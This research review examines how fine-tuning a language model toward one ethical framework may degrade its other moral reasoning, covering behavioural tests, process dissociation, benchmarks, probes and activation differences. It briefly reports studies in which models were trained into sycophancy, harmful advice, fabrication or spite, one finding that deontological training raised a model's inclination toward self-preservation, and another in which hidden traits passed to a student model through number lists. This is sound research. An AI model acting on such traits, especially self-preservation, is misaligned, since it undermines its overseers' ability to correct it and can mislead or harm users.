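Higher scores mean more harmful answers. Telling the copies to disregard the linked value reduced harm substantially, and more than an ordinary safety instruction did. This supports a connection between the value and the harm, but none of the prompts told a copy to disregard an unrelated value. That instruction might have reduced harm just as much by making the model more cautious.

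### Why the results differ

The three training studies conflict less than they appear to, because each measured a different side effect. Nie and colleagues measured how far the other values moved on average, Chen and Shen tested whether values moved together from scene to scene, and Choi and colleagues tested whether the model wrote more harmful text. A training run could do well on one measure and badly on another. Choi and colleagues also set all ten values at once, so their models had no non-target values.

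The training data probably matter too. Nie and colleagues included examples meant to keep the other nine values unchanged, whereas Chen and Shen trained only on items about the target. Nie and colleagues also trained the models to produce a single digit, which leaves less room for style to change than the written arguments Choi and colleagues used. Fine-tuning a model on long utilitarian answers is closer to what Choi and colleagues did, so a developer who does this should check general behaviour such as toxicity as well as the other frameworks.

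Researchers could test the first explanation by training one model toward the same value with and without the examples that keep the other values unchanged, then reporting the size and direction of the change in each value. The containment that Nie and colleagues found may also depend on their questions, because each covers only one value. A model can rate security 1 and benevolence 6 without contradicting itself. It can likewise answer requests that name different frameworks without contradiction, but it must choose between theories to answer a neutral question about Transplant.

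## Testing behaviour before and after training

A developer who has trained a model toward utilitarianism will want to know whether it still reaches deontological verdicts by default, and whether it can still reason like a Kantian when a user asks it to. The same scenarios can answer both questions if the original model and the trained one face them under the same conditions. The test could run as follows:

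1. Collect scenarios in which the theories agree, such as deceiving a friend, and scenarios in which they conflict, such as Transplant. Have several moral philosophers label which acts each theory permits.
2. Write several paraphrases of each scenario, and swap the order of the possible answers in half of them.
3. Put each version to the model with a neutral instruction, then with an instruction that names each framework in turn.
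4. Score each framework on its own scale, unlike An and Du's softmax, so that one score can rise without lowering the others.
5. Score the reasons separately from the verdict, and score every answer for the rival framework as well as the requested one.
6. Choose the main measure and the largest acceptable loss before training starts.
7. Fine-tune several copies toward the target framework and several more on neutral data, then give all of them the same test.

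The developer may have intended the trained model to approve of Transplant by default, but if it approves of deceiving a friend, it has become worse by the standards of both theories.

If a model scores lower after training when asked for a Kantian analysis, it may have lost knowledge of Kant's views, or training may have led it to give utilitarian answers regardless of the instruction. Multiple-choice questions, such as which of four arguments a Kantian would give, can help distinguish the two. A model that picks the right argument but writes a utilitarian one when asked for a Kantian analysis has kept the knowledge but stopped following the request.

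Paraphrases matter because models contradict themselves even without further training. For *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum gave three models three versions of each scenario under one ethical theory at a time, then translated the answers into logical statements. For some combinations of theory and scenario, up to 78% of comparisons revealed a contradiction. Some versions changed the moral tension slightly, so not every contradiction was an error. But a developer who used one wording before training and another afterwards could easily mistake this instability for damage caused by the training.

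A model's answers can become more stable without becoming better, so testing only for consistency can make training look more successful than it was. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that researchers rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments. After training, its verdicts changed less when the researchers reordered the material, but it got worse at identifying the morals of fables and accepted users' framing more often.

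Testers also need to keep the verdict and reasons in the same order before and after training. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that models lean toward deontological reasons when they reason before answering, but toward consequentialist ones when they explain an answer afterwards. If the order changed between tests, the resulting shift in reasons could be mistaken for an effect of training.

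### Process dissociation

Most dilemma tests count an answer as utilitarian if it accepts a harmful act and as deontological if it rejects the act, so one count can rise only if the other falls. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) avoids this by adapting process dissociation, a method from memory research, to estimate the two tendencies separately.

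The method needs two versions of each dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes a dilemma in which a driver is about to hit a mother and child and can avoid them only by swerving. In the incongruent version, the car would hit one old woman instead, so swerving does harm but maximises welfare. In the congruent version, it would hit a group of children, so a utilitarian and a deontologist would both reject swerving.

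The method assumes that an answer follows the outcomes with probability U. If it doesn't, it rejects the harm anyway with probability D, and otherwise accepts it. The rates of rejection are therefore

*p*<sub>congruent</sub> = U + (1 − U)D

*p*<sub>incongruent</sub> = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and rearranging the second gives D:

U = *p*<sub>congruent</sub> − *p*<sub>incongruent</sub>

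D = *p*<sub>incongruent</sub>/(1 − U)

The invented figures below show two ways in which the same model might change after utilitarian training.

| | Before | After, case one | After, case two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects harm that does not maximise welfare | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Rejects harm that maximises welfare | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| U | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

In both cases, the rate of deontological answers to the conflict dilemmas halves, from 0.60 to 0.30, so a test that used only those dilemmas would give the two models the same score. In case one, the model still rejects harm that does no net good, and most of the change comes from its greater sensitivity to outcomes. In case two, the model accepts 40% of the harms that both theories condemn. Its U hasn't risen, so it has become more tolerant of harm without becoming more utilitarian.

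Studies of people offer some evidence that U and D measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a distracting mental task lowered U but not D, while encouraging empathy raised D but not U. Ludwig and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which the average correlation between the two was 0.10. The processes behind a language model's answers could be quite different from those behind a person's.

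Testers would need far more dilemmas than psychologists normally use. If the answers are independent, the D of 0.75 in case one would have a margin of error of about 0.4 with the standard ten dilemmas of each version. With 100 of each, the margin would still be about 0.12, so the fall from 0.86 could be due to chance.

### What happens when the method meets language models

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used process dissociation to measure the people who talked to a model rather than the model. They gave GPT-4o either deontological or utilitarian principles and had participants discuss 20 dilemmas with it. In their first experiment, with 124 people, the deontological version raised participants' D and the utilitarian version raised their U, and each left the other measure about the same. Both shifts were still present two weeks later.

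That experiment had no control group that took the test repeatedly without talking to a chatbot. A second experiment, with 274 people, had a control group, and participants who had talked to the deontological version had a lower U than the controls. In a fine-tuned model, the same result would count as spillover onto the non-target framework. The results from people at least show that the method can detect a change in one tendency alone as well as changes in two at once.

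Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five participants who gave only utilitarian answers, because their U was 1 and the formula for D then divides zero by zero. D would also be undefined for a model if utilitarian training succeeded completely. Testers could then run the dilemmas again with an instruction to reason as a Kantian. A high D under that instruction would show that the model can still reject harm on request, even if it never does so by default.

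Rates of U and D can also be calculated from Wu and Deng's (2025) *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, which tested three models on 12 realistic scenarios, each with four versions. A moral norm prohibits the act in two versions and requires it in the other two. *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*, a study of people, calculated U and D from the prohibited acts alone, and the table does the same with Wu and Deng's figures.

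| Model | Rejects prohibited acts with net costs | Rejects prohibited acts with net benefits | U | D | Accepts required acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

Qwen has a perfect D, but it accepts only half of the acts that a norm *requires*. A committed deontologist would accept them all, so some of Qwen's apparent deontology must be a bias toward inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans and found that the models had a stronger bias toward inaction than people did. Fine-tuning that reduced this bias would lower a model's D even if moral norms affected its answers as much as before.

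The CNI model, which Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, addresses this by using all four versions. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Wu and Deng report a C of 0, an N of 0.50 and an I of 1 for Qwen, meaning that it follows the norm half the time and otherwise does nothing.

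The CNI model can also reveal a change like case two in people. A comment on the philosophy site Minds Online reports that psychopaths were less sensitive to both consequences and norms, and more willing to act regardless of either, though they may appear to make more utilitarian judgments.

Different models can likewise become more tolerant of harm for different reasons. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of a model discuss dilemmas in groups of two or three. In all six models they tested, the groups were more willing than a single copy to harm one person directly for the benefit of others. On the CNI dilemmas, GPT-4.1 groups became more permissive only when breaking a norm had the best consequences. Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which would give a developer much more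 reason to worry.

Neither method measures how well a model understands deontology. D counts any rejection of harm, whatever the reason. Ludwig and colleagues note that in people D may reflect an emotional aversion to harm as well as explicit moral principles, and in a model it may reflect safety training. Deontologists also don't reject every harmful act. Most people accept dividing a scarce drug among five patients when this leaves a sixth to die, because the death is a side effect, but they reject killing someone for organs. Many deontologists draw the same distinction. A model that rejected both acts would get a higher D than one that rejected only the killing, but it would not be a better deontologist.

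Lyu and colleagues also point out that dilemmas assume the harm will certainly have the stated result and there is no alternative. A model may reject smothering a baby to save a group from soldiers because the soldiers might not find the group even if the baby lived. Testers can only discover this by reading the model's reasons.

### Existing test sets

*MoReBench* (2025) is the most useful existing resource for scoring the reasons given in an answer. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for its 1,000 scenarios. Criteria include whether an answer identifies a particular consideration or weighs two against each other. Each has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential. To check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion, other experts wrote good arguments for opposite verdicts on 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored nearly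 the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55.

A companion set, MoReBench-Theory, tests how well models reason within a framework they are asked to use. It has 30 scenarios for each of five theories: Kantian deontology, Bentham's act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics and two kinds of social contract theory. The 14 models tested averaged 65.9% on Kantian reasoning and 64.8% on utilitarian reasoning, compared with 58.0% on virtue ethics and 56.7% on David Gauthier's contract theory. The paper suggests that models favour Kantian and utilitarian reasoning because these theories are prominent in academic writing, or as a side effect of training on human preferences.

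The evidence for this favouritism is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Each theory has its own scenarios and criteria, so every model would score higher on Kantian reasoning if the Kantian criteria were easier to meet. The tests can't rule this out because they treated the models as the sample. This problem doesn't arise when a developer compares one model's Kantian score before and after training, because both scores come from the same items.

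With only 30 scenarios per theory, small losses would be hard to detect. If the change in score had a standard deviation of 15 points across scenarios, the average change would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points. Each scenario's criteria also cover only one theory, so testers would have to write more criteria to score the same answer under a rival theory.

*MoReBench* also gives a length-corrected score, which multiplies the original score by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters in the answers. Fine-tuning often changes how much a model writes, and longer answers can inflate the uncorrected score because they have more chances to meet a criterion. But the correction can mislead too, since a model that met the same criteria in answers 20% longer would lose a sixth of its corrected score. Testers should report both scores and the average length. They should also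 check their code, because the printed formula, read literally, rewards answers for meeting criteria with negative weights, which is the opposite of what the paper describes.

MoralChoice, a 2023 survey by Scherrer and colleagues, is better suited to testing default verdicts. According to *Incoherent by Design?*, it tested 28 models on scenarios of high and low moral ambiguity and measured how consistently each model chose. The low-ambiguity scenarios could show whether a trained model still avoids obvious wrongs. The high-ambiguity scenarios do not necessarily involve conflicts between theories, because people can disagree about a case on which Kant and Bentham would agree. An and Du's dilemmas, most of which turned out not to be conflicts, appear to come from this part of MoralChoice. A developer would need to label the scenarios by theory and keep any used in training out of the test.

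*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models agree with utilitarian ideas. It adapts the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire for people, and adds 90 new ones. Some statements measure impartial beneficence, the view that we should help others as much as possible whoever they are. The rest measure instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people for a greater good.

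Models rate each statement from 1 to 7 under six instructions, some of which reverse the scale. A model that always answers 7 therefore scores near the midpoint instead of appearing to agree with everything. Marraffini and colleagues discarded 5 of 30 measurements because the answers varied too much, although they chose the cutoff by eye.

One study of 15 models concluded that most endorsed impartial beneficence more than ordinary people do and rejected instrumental harm more. The finding on instrumental harm held for more of the models. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored no higher on beneficence than the human average of 3.65. All of these models are now old, so a developer would need new baseline scores.

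Measuring impartial beneficence and instrumental harm on separate scales helps in judging side effects, because many deontologists can accept a strong duty to help strangers. If utilitarian training raised only the impartial beneficence score, it might do little damage to the model's deontology. A rise in the instrumental harm score would be more worrying. However, both scales measure only what the model endorses.

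### Deciding whether a loss is real

Testers should compare the two models item by item. Suppose 400 scenarios ask for Kantian reasoning. After training, the model fails 30 that it used to pass and passes 12 that it used to fail. The net loss is 18 out of 400, or 4.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(30 + 12 − 18²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.031

so the loss is 4.5 points, give or take 3.1. If the scores were 80% before and 75.5% after, and the testers compared them as if they came from different scenarios, the margin would be 5.8 points and the loss could be chance.

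A real loss can still be small enough to accept. Suppose the developer decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 3 points. The interval runs from 1.4 to 7.6, so the model almost certainly got worse, but the loss could be above or below the limit. To release the model with confidence, the developer would want the whole interval to lie below 3. If training had caused no loss and a similar share of answers changed, the test would need about 900 scenarios to have an 80% chance of producing an interval entirely below 3 points.

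These calculations work only if the scenarios differ from one another. A hundred scenarios in four wordings are not 400 independent items, so testers should first average the results across each scenario's wordings. Repeating a question can add even less information. Wu and Deng asked each question ten times at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Qwen's acceptance rates are all whole twelfths, which suggests that the model gave the same answer to all ten repeats of each question. Their published margins for Qwen are about 6 points, but 12 independent answers would give a margin of about 28 points for a rate of 42%.

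The paired calculation also covers only one trained copy. Another copy, trained on the same data with a different random seed (a number that determines things like the order of the examples), might lose more or less. Training several copies shows how much the loss varies.

The neutral control copies then show how much of the loss any fine-tuning would have caused. Their training data should match the utilitarian data in length, format and quantity, and preferably come from the same writer, but contain no moral reasoning. This precaution is worthwhile because Choi and colleagues found that even training on grammar correction changed how toxic a model was.

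For example, suppose five utilitarian copies lose 2.0, 3.5, 4.5, 6.0 and 6.5 points, and five control copies lose 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The averages are 4.5 and 1.5, so the utilitarian content accounts for about 3 points of the loss, give or take 2.2. Without the control copies, the developer would have attributed all 4.5 points to that content.

Choosing the main measure in advance protects against chance findings. Testing five frameworks, with and without a named theory, on two kinds of scenario gives 20 comparisons. Even if training had no effect, about one of them would pass a 5% significance test.

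### How the test can mislead

Forcing a model to answer yes or no can hide uncertainty. A small change in its preference may reverse the verdict, while a large loss of confidence may leave it unchanged. If testers allow "neither", they should count agreement and explicit disagreement separately, as *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* does, so that hedging doesn't look like rejection. Testers should also count refusals separately, because a refusal to discuss killing a patient looks the same as a deontological verdict if the scoring records only whether the model approved.

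Using another language model as the judge can also hide damage. *MoReBench* compared its judge with human experts and found an F1 score of about 76% in the worst category, where F1 reflects both missed criteria and false alarms. These errors may change after training, which would make a before-and-after comparison less reliable. The model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* learned to argue for any framework in the same confident style, which a judge might mistake for good reasoning.

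Suppose a judge passes every good Kantian answer, but also passes 10% of the bad ones before training and 25% afterwards, because the trained model sounds more confident. If the share of good answers falls from 80% to 70%, the judge's pass rate will fall only from 82% to 77.5%, less than half the real drop. Testers can catch this by having people grade a random sample of answers from both models, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and then calculating the judge's error rate separately for each model.

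Fine-tuning may also have made the model worse at tasks in general. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* checks for this by testing the same pairs of models on ethics, six language tasks and 14 planning tasks. Adding simple factual questions about the scenarios would help when testing ethical frameworks. If a trained model can no longer work out how many patients would die in Transplant, its poor Kantian analysis may be due to worse comprehension rather than a change specific to Kantian ethics.

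If only the Kantian scores fall, and they fall further than in the control copies, the developer has good evidence of degradation, but these scores can't show whether the damage spread through features the frameworks share.

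## Comparing a model's internal states before and after training

Suppose behavioural tests show that a model trained toward utilitarianism now writes worse Kantian analyses. The model may have lost information that a Kantian judgment needs, or it may still have that information but no longer use it. A developer can often tell which has happened, and at which layers or tokens, by comparing hidden states from before and after training. The comparison can also reveal changes that the behavioural tests miss. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, point out that a moral answer doesn't show which internal features produced it, or how it would change with untested wording.

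### The old probe and a new one

The main procedure needs a set of scenarios that philosophers have labelled by whether Kant's theory permits the act.

1. Before fine-tuning, train a probe on the original model's hidden states for some of the scenarios, and keep the rest for testing.
2. After fine-tuning, run the test scenarios through the trained model with identical prompts, and apply the old probe without changing its weights or its scaling.
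3. Train a new probe on the trained model's hidden states, using the same training scenarios, layer and token as before, and test it on the same held-out scenarios.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the control copies trained on neutral data.

The invented figures below show three ways this could turn out.

| | Old probe | New probe | Kantian answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | – | 85% |
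| Trained copy A | 58% | 89% | 84% |
| Trained copy B | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Trained copy C | 89% | 90% | 60% |

In copy A, the information is encoded differently. The old probe barely works, but a new one works as well as the original did before training. The Kantian answers are no worse, so the later layers have presumably adjusted, and the developer has no reason to hold the model back. In copy B, a linear probe can no longer read the information at that layer. In copy C, both probes work but the answers are 25 points worse, so the model seems to use the information differently.

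### What each result leaves open

A probe trained before fine-tuning can still work after the direction it relies on has rotated considerably. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two fine-tuned successors of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027. A 30° rotation by itself preserves cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between two classes along the old direction, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

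The same paper built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. In successors trained on another model's reasoning, the control directions rotated about as much as the safety direction. A developer who finds a 25° rotation in the deontology direction should therefore check how far directions for tense or sentence length have rotated before attributing it to utilitarian training.

When an old probe fails, the cause may be trivial. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) adapted models by changing their prompts rather than their weights. A probe scored 0.77 to 0.83 on the original hidden states but 0.16 to 0.73 on the adapted ones, and padding the prompts to the same length lowered its scores similarly. Fine-tuning could also shift the hidden states past the probe's threshold, so testers should report AUROC as well as accuracy.

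The result for copy B is the most worrying of the three, but it doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. The information may be readable at another layer, or only by a nonlinear classifier. The model might also compute the Kantian verdict while writing its analysis, so the verdict wouldn't yet be in the hidden state at the end of the prompt. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes one case in which newly trained probes failed too, and concludes that the information was gone. In another case in the paper, continued training had broken the old probe but left the information fully recoverable. Undoing a rotation corrected only about half of that drift, and correcting the rest also required stretching the space. So the angle between two directions can understate how much a representation has changed.

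Choosing which layer to compare is also difficult. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, and found that the layers that changed most were often not the ones that mattered most for the task. A developer who looked only at the layer with the largest change could miss the one responsible for the Kantian answers.

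### When the information stays but its use changes

Something like copy C does occur. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether statements, some containing a negation, were true. Probes could read the truth of the statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training fixed this.

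In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages. Probe results at the text's own tokens changed little, so a developer relying on them would have missed both effects.

Laubrock swapped hidden states between versions of a model to locate such a change. From the middle layers onward, swapping the states at the tokens *after* the text transferred the change in authorship judgments, while swapping the states of the text itself did not. The same test would work for copy C. If restoring the original states at the question's tokens brings back the good Kantian answers, the model still represents the scenario well enough, and the problem is how it uses that representation to answer. Without this test, the result for copy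 C remains ambiguous, because the probe may detect something the model never used, such as the mere mention of a promise.

The length of training probably affects which result a developer sees. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules but could still interpret them in context. Their representations of those rules faded only after orders of magnitude more training. The researchers saw a similar gap in a bilingual model fine-tuned on one language.

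By analogy, a model might stop producing Kantian arguments unprompted early in utilitarian training but still follow one that a user makes. In the grammar experiments, the time until a behaviour disappeared was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, but the time until the representation faded was proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate would double the first time and quadruple the second. If this holds for ethics, a developer who uses a low learning rate and stops once the model reaches the target is more likely to end up with copy C than copy B.

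### Traces on unrelated text

The probe comparison works only if the developer already knows which framework to check. Model diffing compares two versions of a model more openly, to find out what changed. For the Activation Difference Lens, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the old hidden states from the new ones for the first five tokens and averaged the differences at each position. They interpreted the averages in two ways:

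- They inserted an average into a model's hidden state and looked at which words the model then favoured. In the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning data.
- They added it to the fine-tuned model's hidden states as a steering vector. The model then wrote text resembling its training data, even in response to unrelated requests.

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a word-guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. A GPT-5 agent tried to work out what each model had learned. With the activation differences and five test prompts, the agent identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the differences, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

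Minder and colleagues suspect a kind of overfitting, in which the model lowers its loss by always representing the subject that the training examples share. When they removed the difference from the fine-tuned models' hidden states, all three models they tested predicted the fine-tuning text worse, and two predicted ordinary text better. Mixing in a tenth as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data weakened the traces substantially, although one model also learned its false facts less well. General chat training left little or no trace.

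The method would probably turn up words such as "welfare" and "outcomes" in a model fine-tuned only on utilitarian answers. That would show that the subject had spread to texts with no moral content, but not that the model's Kantian analyses had got worse. Words the developer hadn't trained for, such as words of refusal or contempt for rules, would be more informative. A faint trace would be weak evidence that the training had few side effects. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues mixed in ordinary helpful answers, which may well have weakened any trace, but their consequentialist training still sharply reduced agreement with deontology.

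### Whether movement along a direction predicts behaviour

A developer can interpret the activation difference more specifically by measuring how far it points along a known direction. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues did this for character traits such as sycophancy, using vectors built from answers that did and didn't show each trait. After fine-tuning, models whose hidden states had moved further along a trait's vector tended to express that trait more strongly.

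Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found the same relationship after fine-tuning a Llama and a Qwen model on answers written to be evil, sycophantic or full of fabrications. This supports the method, but it was an easier test than detecting side effects, because the training data expressed the same traits the vectors measured. A developer worried about spillover would want to predict changes in Kantian reasoning caused by training meant to teach something else.

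Vectors can also give confusing results on training data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight vectors to compare two ways of teaching a model the same false facts. The vectors had perfectly identified held-out examples of their traits, but only the sycophancy vector separated the two training sets on every fact. The paper calls sycophancy the hardest of the traits to interpret as a sign of misalignment.

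A vector extracted from the original model may still work on the trained one. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a sycophancy vector extracted after about 0.2% of pretraining still made the finished base model more sycophantic. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) mapped 53 traits with such vectors but leaves open whether the map holds after fine-tuning. It is therefore safer to extract the vector again from the trained model and compare the two vectors.

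Some movement along a vector will be unrelated to the training target. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned 24 copies of an 8-billion-parameter base model, each toward a different trait, and measured how their hidden states moved on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of movements had positive cosines, including pairs for opposite traits. A shared component accounted for about half of each movement's length. After it was removed, traits with opposite effects on behaviour were no more opposed internally than randomly chosen pairs. A developer can correct for this general drift by subtracting the average movement of the neutral control copies.

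### What a vector's name guarantees

A vector labelled "deontology" may respond just as much to utilitarianism, as the competing-target test showed for steering. Suppose the Kantian and utilitarian vectors have a cosine of 0.87, about what Xu and Sun found, and training moves a model's hidden states one unit along the utilitarian vector. Their projection onto the Kantian vector then rises by 0.87, and a developer who checked only that vector would conclude that the model had become more Kantian.

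The developer should therefore compare the readings on both vectors. Here the utilitarian reading rises by 1 and the Kantian reading by 0.87, a difference of 0.13 in favour of utilitarianism. If training had moved the model along the Kantian vector instead, the difference would be −0.13. The sign indicates which vector the model moved along, but noise could easily hide a difference this small.

Vectors for character traits overlap too. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between its vectors for nervousness and carelessness. Steering with the nervousness vector also raised carelessness, though by less than it raised nervousness. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) concludes that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusals. In its experiments, this mostly made models safer, but not when the researchers used a sycophancy vector on a Llama model.

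Labels on individual neurons need the same caution. Dasdan and colleagues used an automated system to describe what neurons respond to. On 54 moral prompts, it gave ethics-related labels to about 5% of the neurons it listed. They point out that this small share doesn't mean ethics plays a small part in the answers, and that a strongly active neuron may not affect the answer at all. If the share fell to 3% after utilitarian training, the developer would know that the labels had changed, but not whether ethics played a smaller part in the model's answers.

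### The experiment that would test the whole claim

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan's warning makes a prediction that none of these comparisons tests: that training on one framework will do the most harm to the frameworks that overlap with it most. Their five frameworks form 20 ordered pairs, such as training on deontology and testing virtue ethics. An experiment could proceed as follows:

1. In the original model, measure the overlap for each pair by the cosine between directions, by probe transfer on matched scenarios, and by how far one framework's vector can replace the other's in steering.
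2. Measure how similar the training answers for one framework are to the test items and reference answers for the other, in vocabulary, meaning and verdicts.
3. Train several copies toward each framework, and several on neutral data.
4. Test how well every copy applies each of the five frameworks on request. The loss for a pair is the control copies' average score minus the trained copies' average score.
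5. Fit the equation

loss<sub>AB</sub> = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>·overlap<sub>AB</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>·similarity<sub>AB</sub>

where A is the framework trained and B the framework tested. If overlap does the damage, *b*<sub>1</sub> should be clearly positive, and adding overlap should improve predictions for pairs left out of the fit. If *b*<sub>1</sub> is near zero once similarity is included, the texts explain the losses just as well without any appeal to shared features.

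Twenty pairs from one model are too few to settle the question. Even if the pairs were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, and they aren't independent, since each framework appears in eight of them. Repeating the experiment in a dozen models would provide more data and also allow comparisons between models. The texts are the same in every model, so their similarity can't explain why the loss on deontology is greater in one model than in another. If the losses were greater in the models where the two frameworks overlap more, that would be much better evidence for the claim.

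Overlap can magnify benefits as well as harm, so the researchers should fit the equation separately to scenarios where the theories agree and scenarios where they conflict.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a model's internal states before and after training toward an ethical framework, although several have done parts of this. Hunter and colleagues come closest. In their main experiments, they pushed three models toward each of 24 traits, including deontological, utilitarian and virtue ethics, and measured the effect on the other 23. Supervised fine-tuning used only 50 examples per trait. On average, the other traits shifted about a quarter as much as the target trait. Some of the side effects were strange. Training on deontological ethics made models more inclined toward self-preservation, and training on virtue ethics made them more spiteful.

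The best predictor of these side effects was the same training data's effect on the other two models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. We would expect this if the data determined the side effects, but similar internal representations across the models could also explain it. Hunter and colleagues did not test whether overlap measured before training predicts spillover. They also scored how strongly answers expressed a framework, not how well they applied it. Reinforcement learning toward utilitarianism did not raise even the utilitarian score by the minimum they set in any of the three models, so anyone running the larger experiment should first check that the training works.

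Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared internal measures with a measure of the data, though for preferences such as favourite colours. They told a teacher model to prefer one of 30 colours, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student model on the lists. They then measured how much more likely the student had become to name each of the 30 colours. They repeated the experiment with cities, animals and trees. The data measure compared how two preferences changed the numbers the teacher was likely to write. Across twelve settings, its correlation with the transfer between preferences ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. An internal measure, based on steering with the teacher's vector, did better in all twelve, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81. These correlations include each preference's effect on itself, which may raise them.

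Li, Sen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a model on one language task harms its performance on an unrelated task more when the two tasks rely on the same components. They identified the components each task depended on most, then fine-tuned models on one task and tested them on another. Across 24 pairs of tasks, greater overlap in those components went with greater losses on the second task. When they froze the shared components and trained only the rest of the model, the models recovered part of the lost performance. The experiment above would be more useful if researchers also froze what the two ethical frameworks share, because this could show that the overlap causes the loss.

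Similar wording alone may not explain such interference. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) trained models on 100 target concepts alongside either closely or loosely related ones, after removing the object words they shared with the targets. On average, the models still assigned correct answers about the targets a probability 11.6 points lower when the other concepts were closely related. Researchers could likewise write utilitarian training answers that avoid the vocabulary of the Kantian test. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers another check. Interference between overlapping representations should harm similar material most, whereas a general change in how a model answers should harm all material about equally. If utilitarian training lowered the scores for the other four frameworks equally, however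 much each overlapped with utilitarianism, shared features would be an unlikely explanation.
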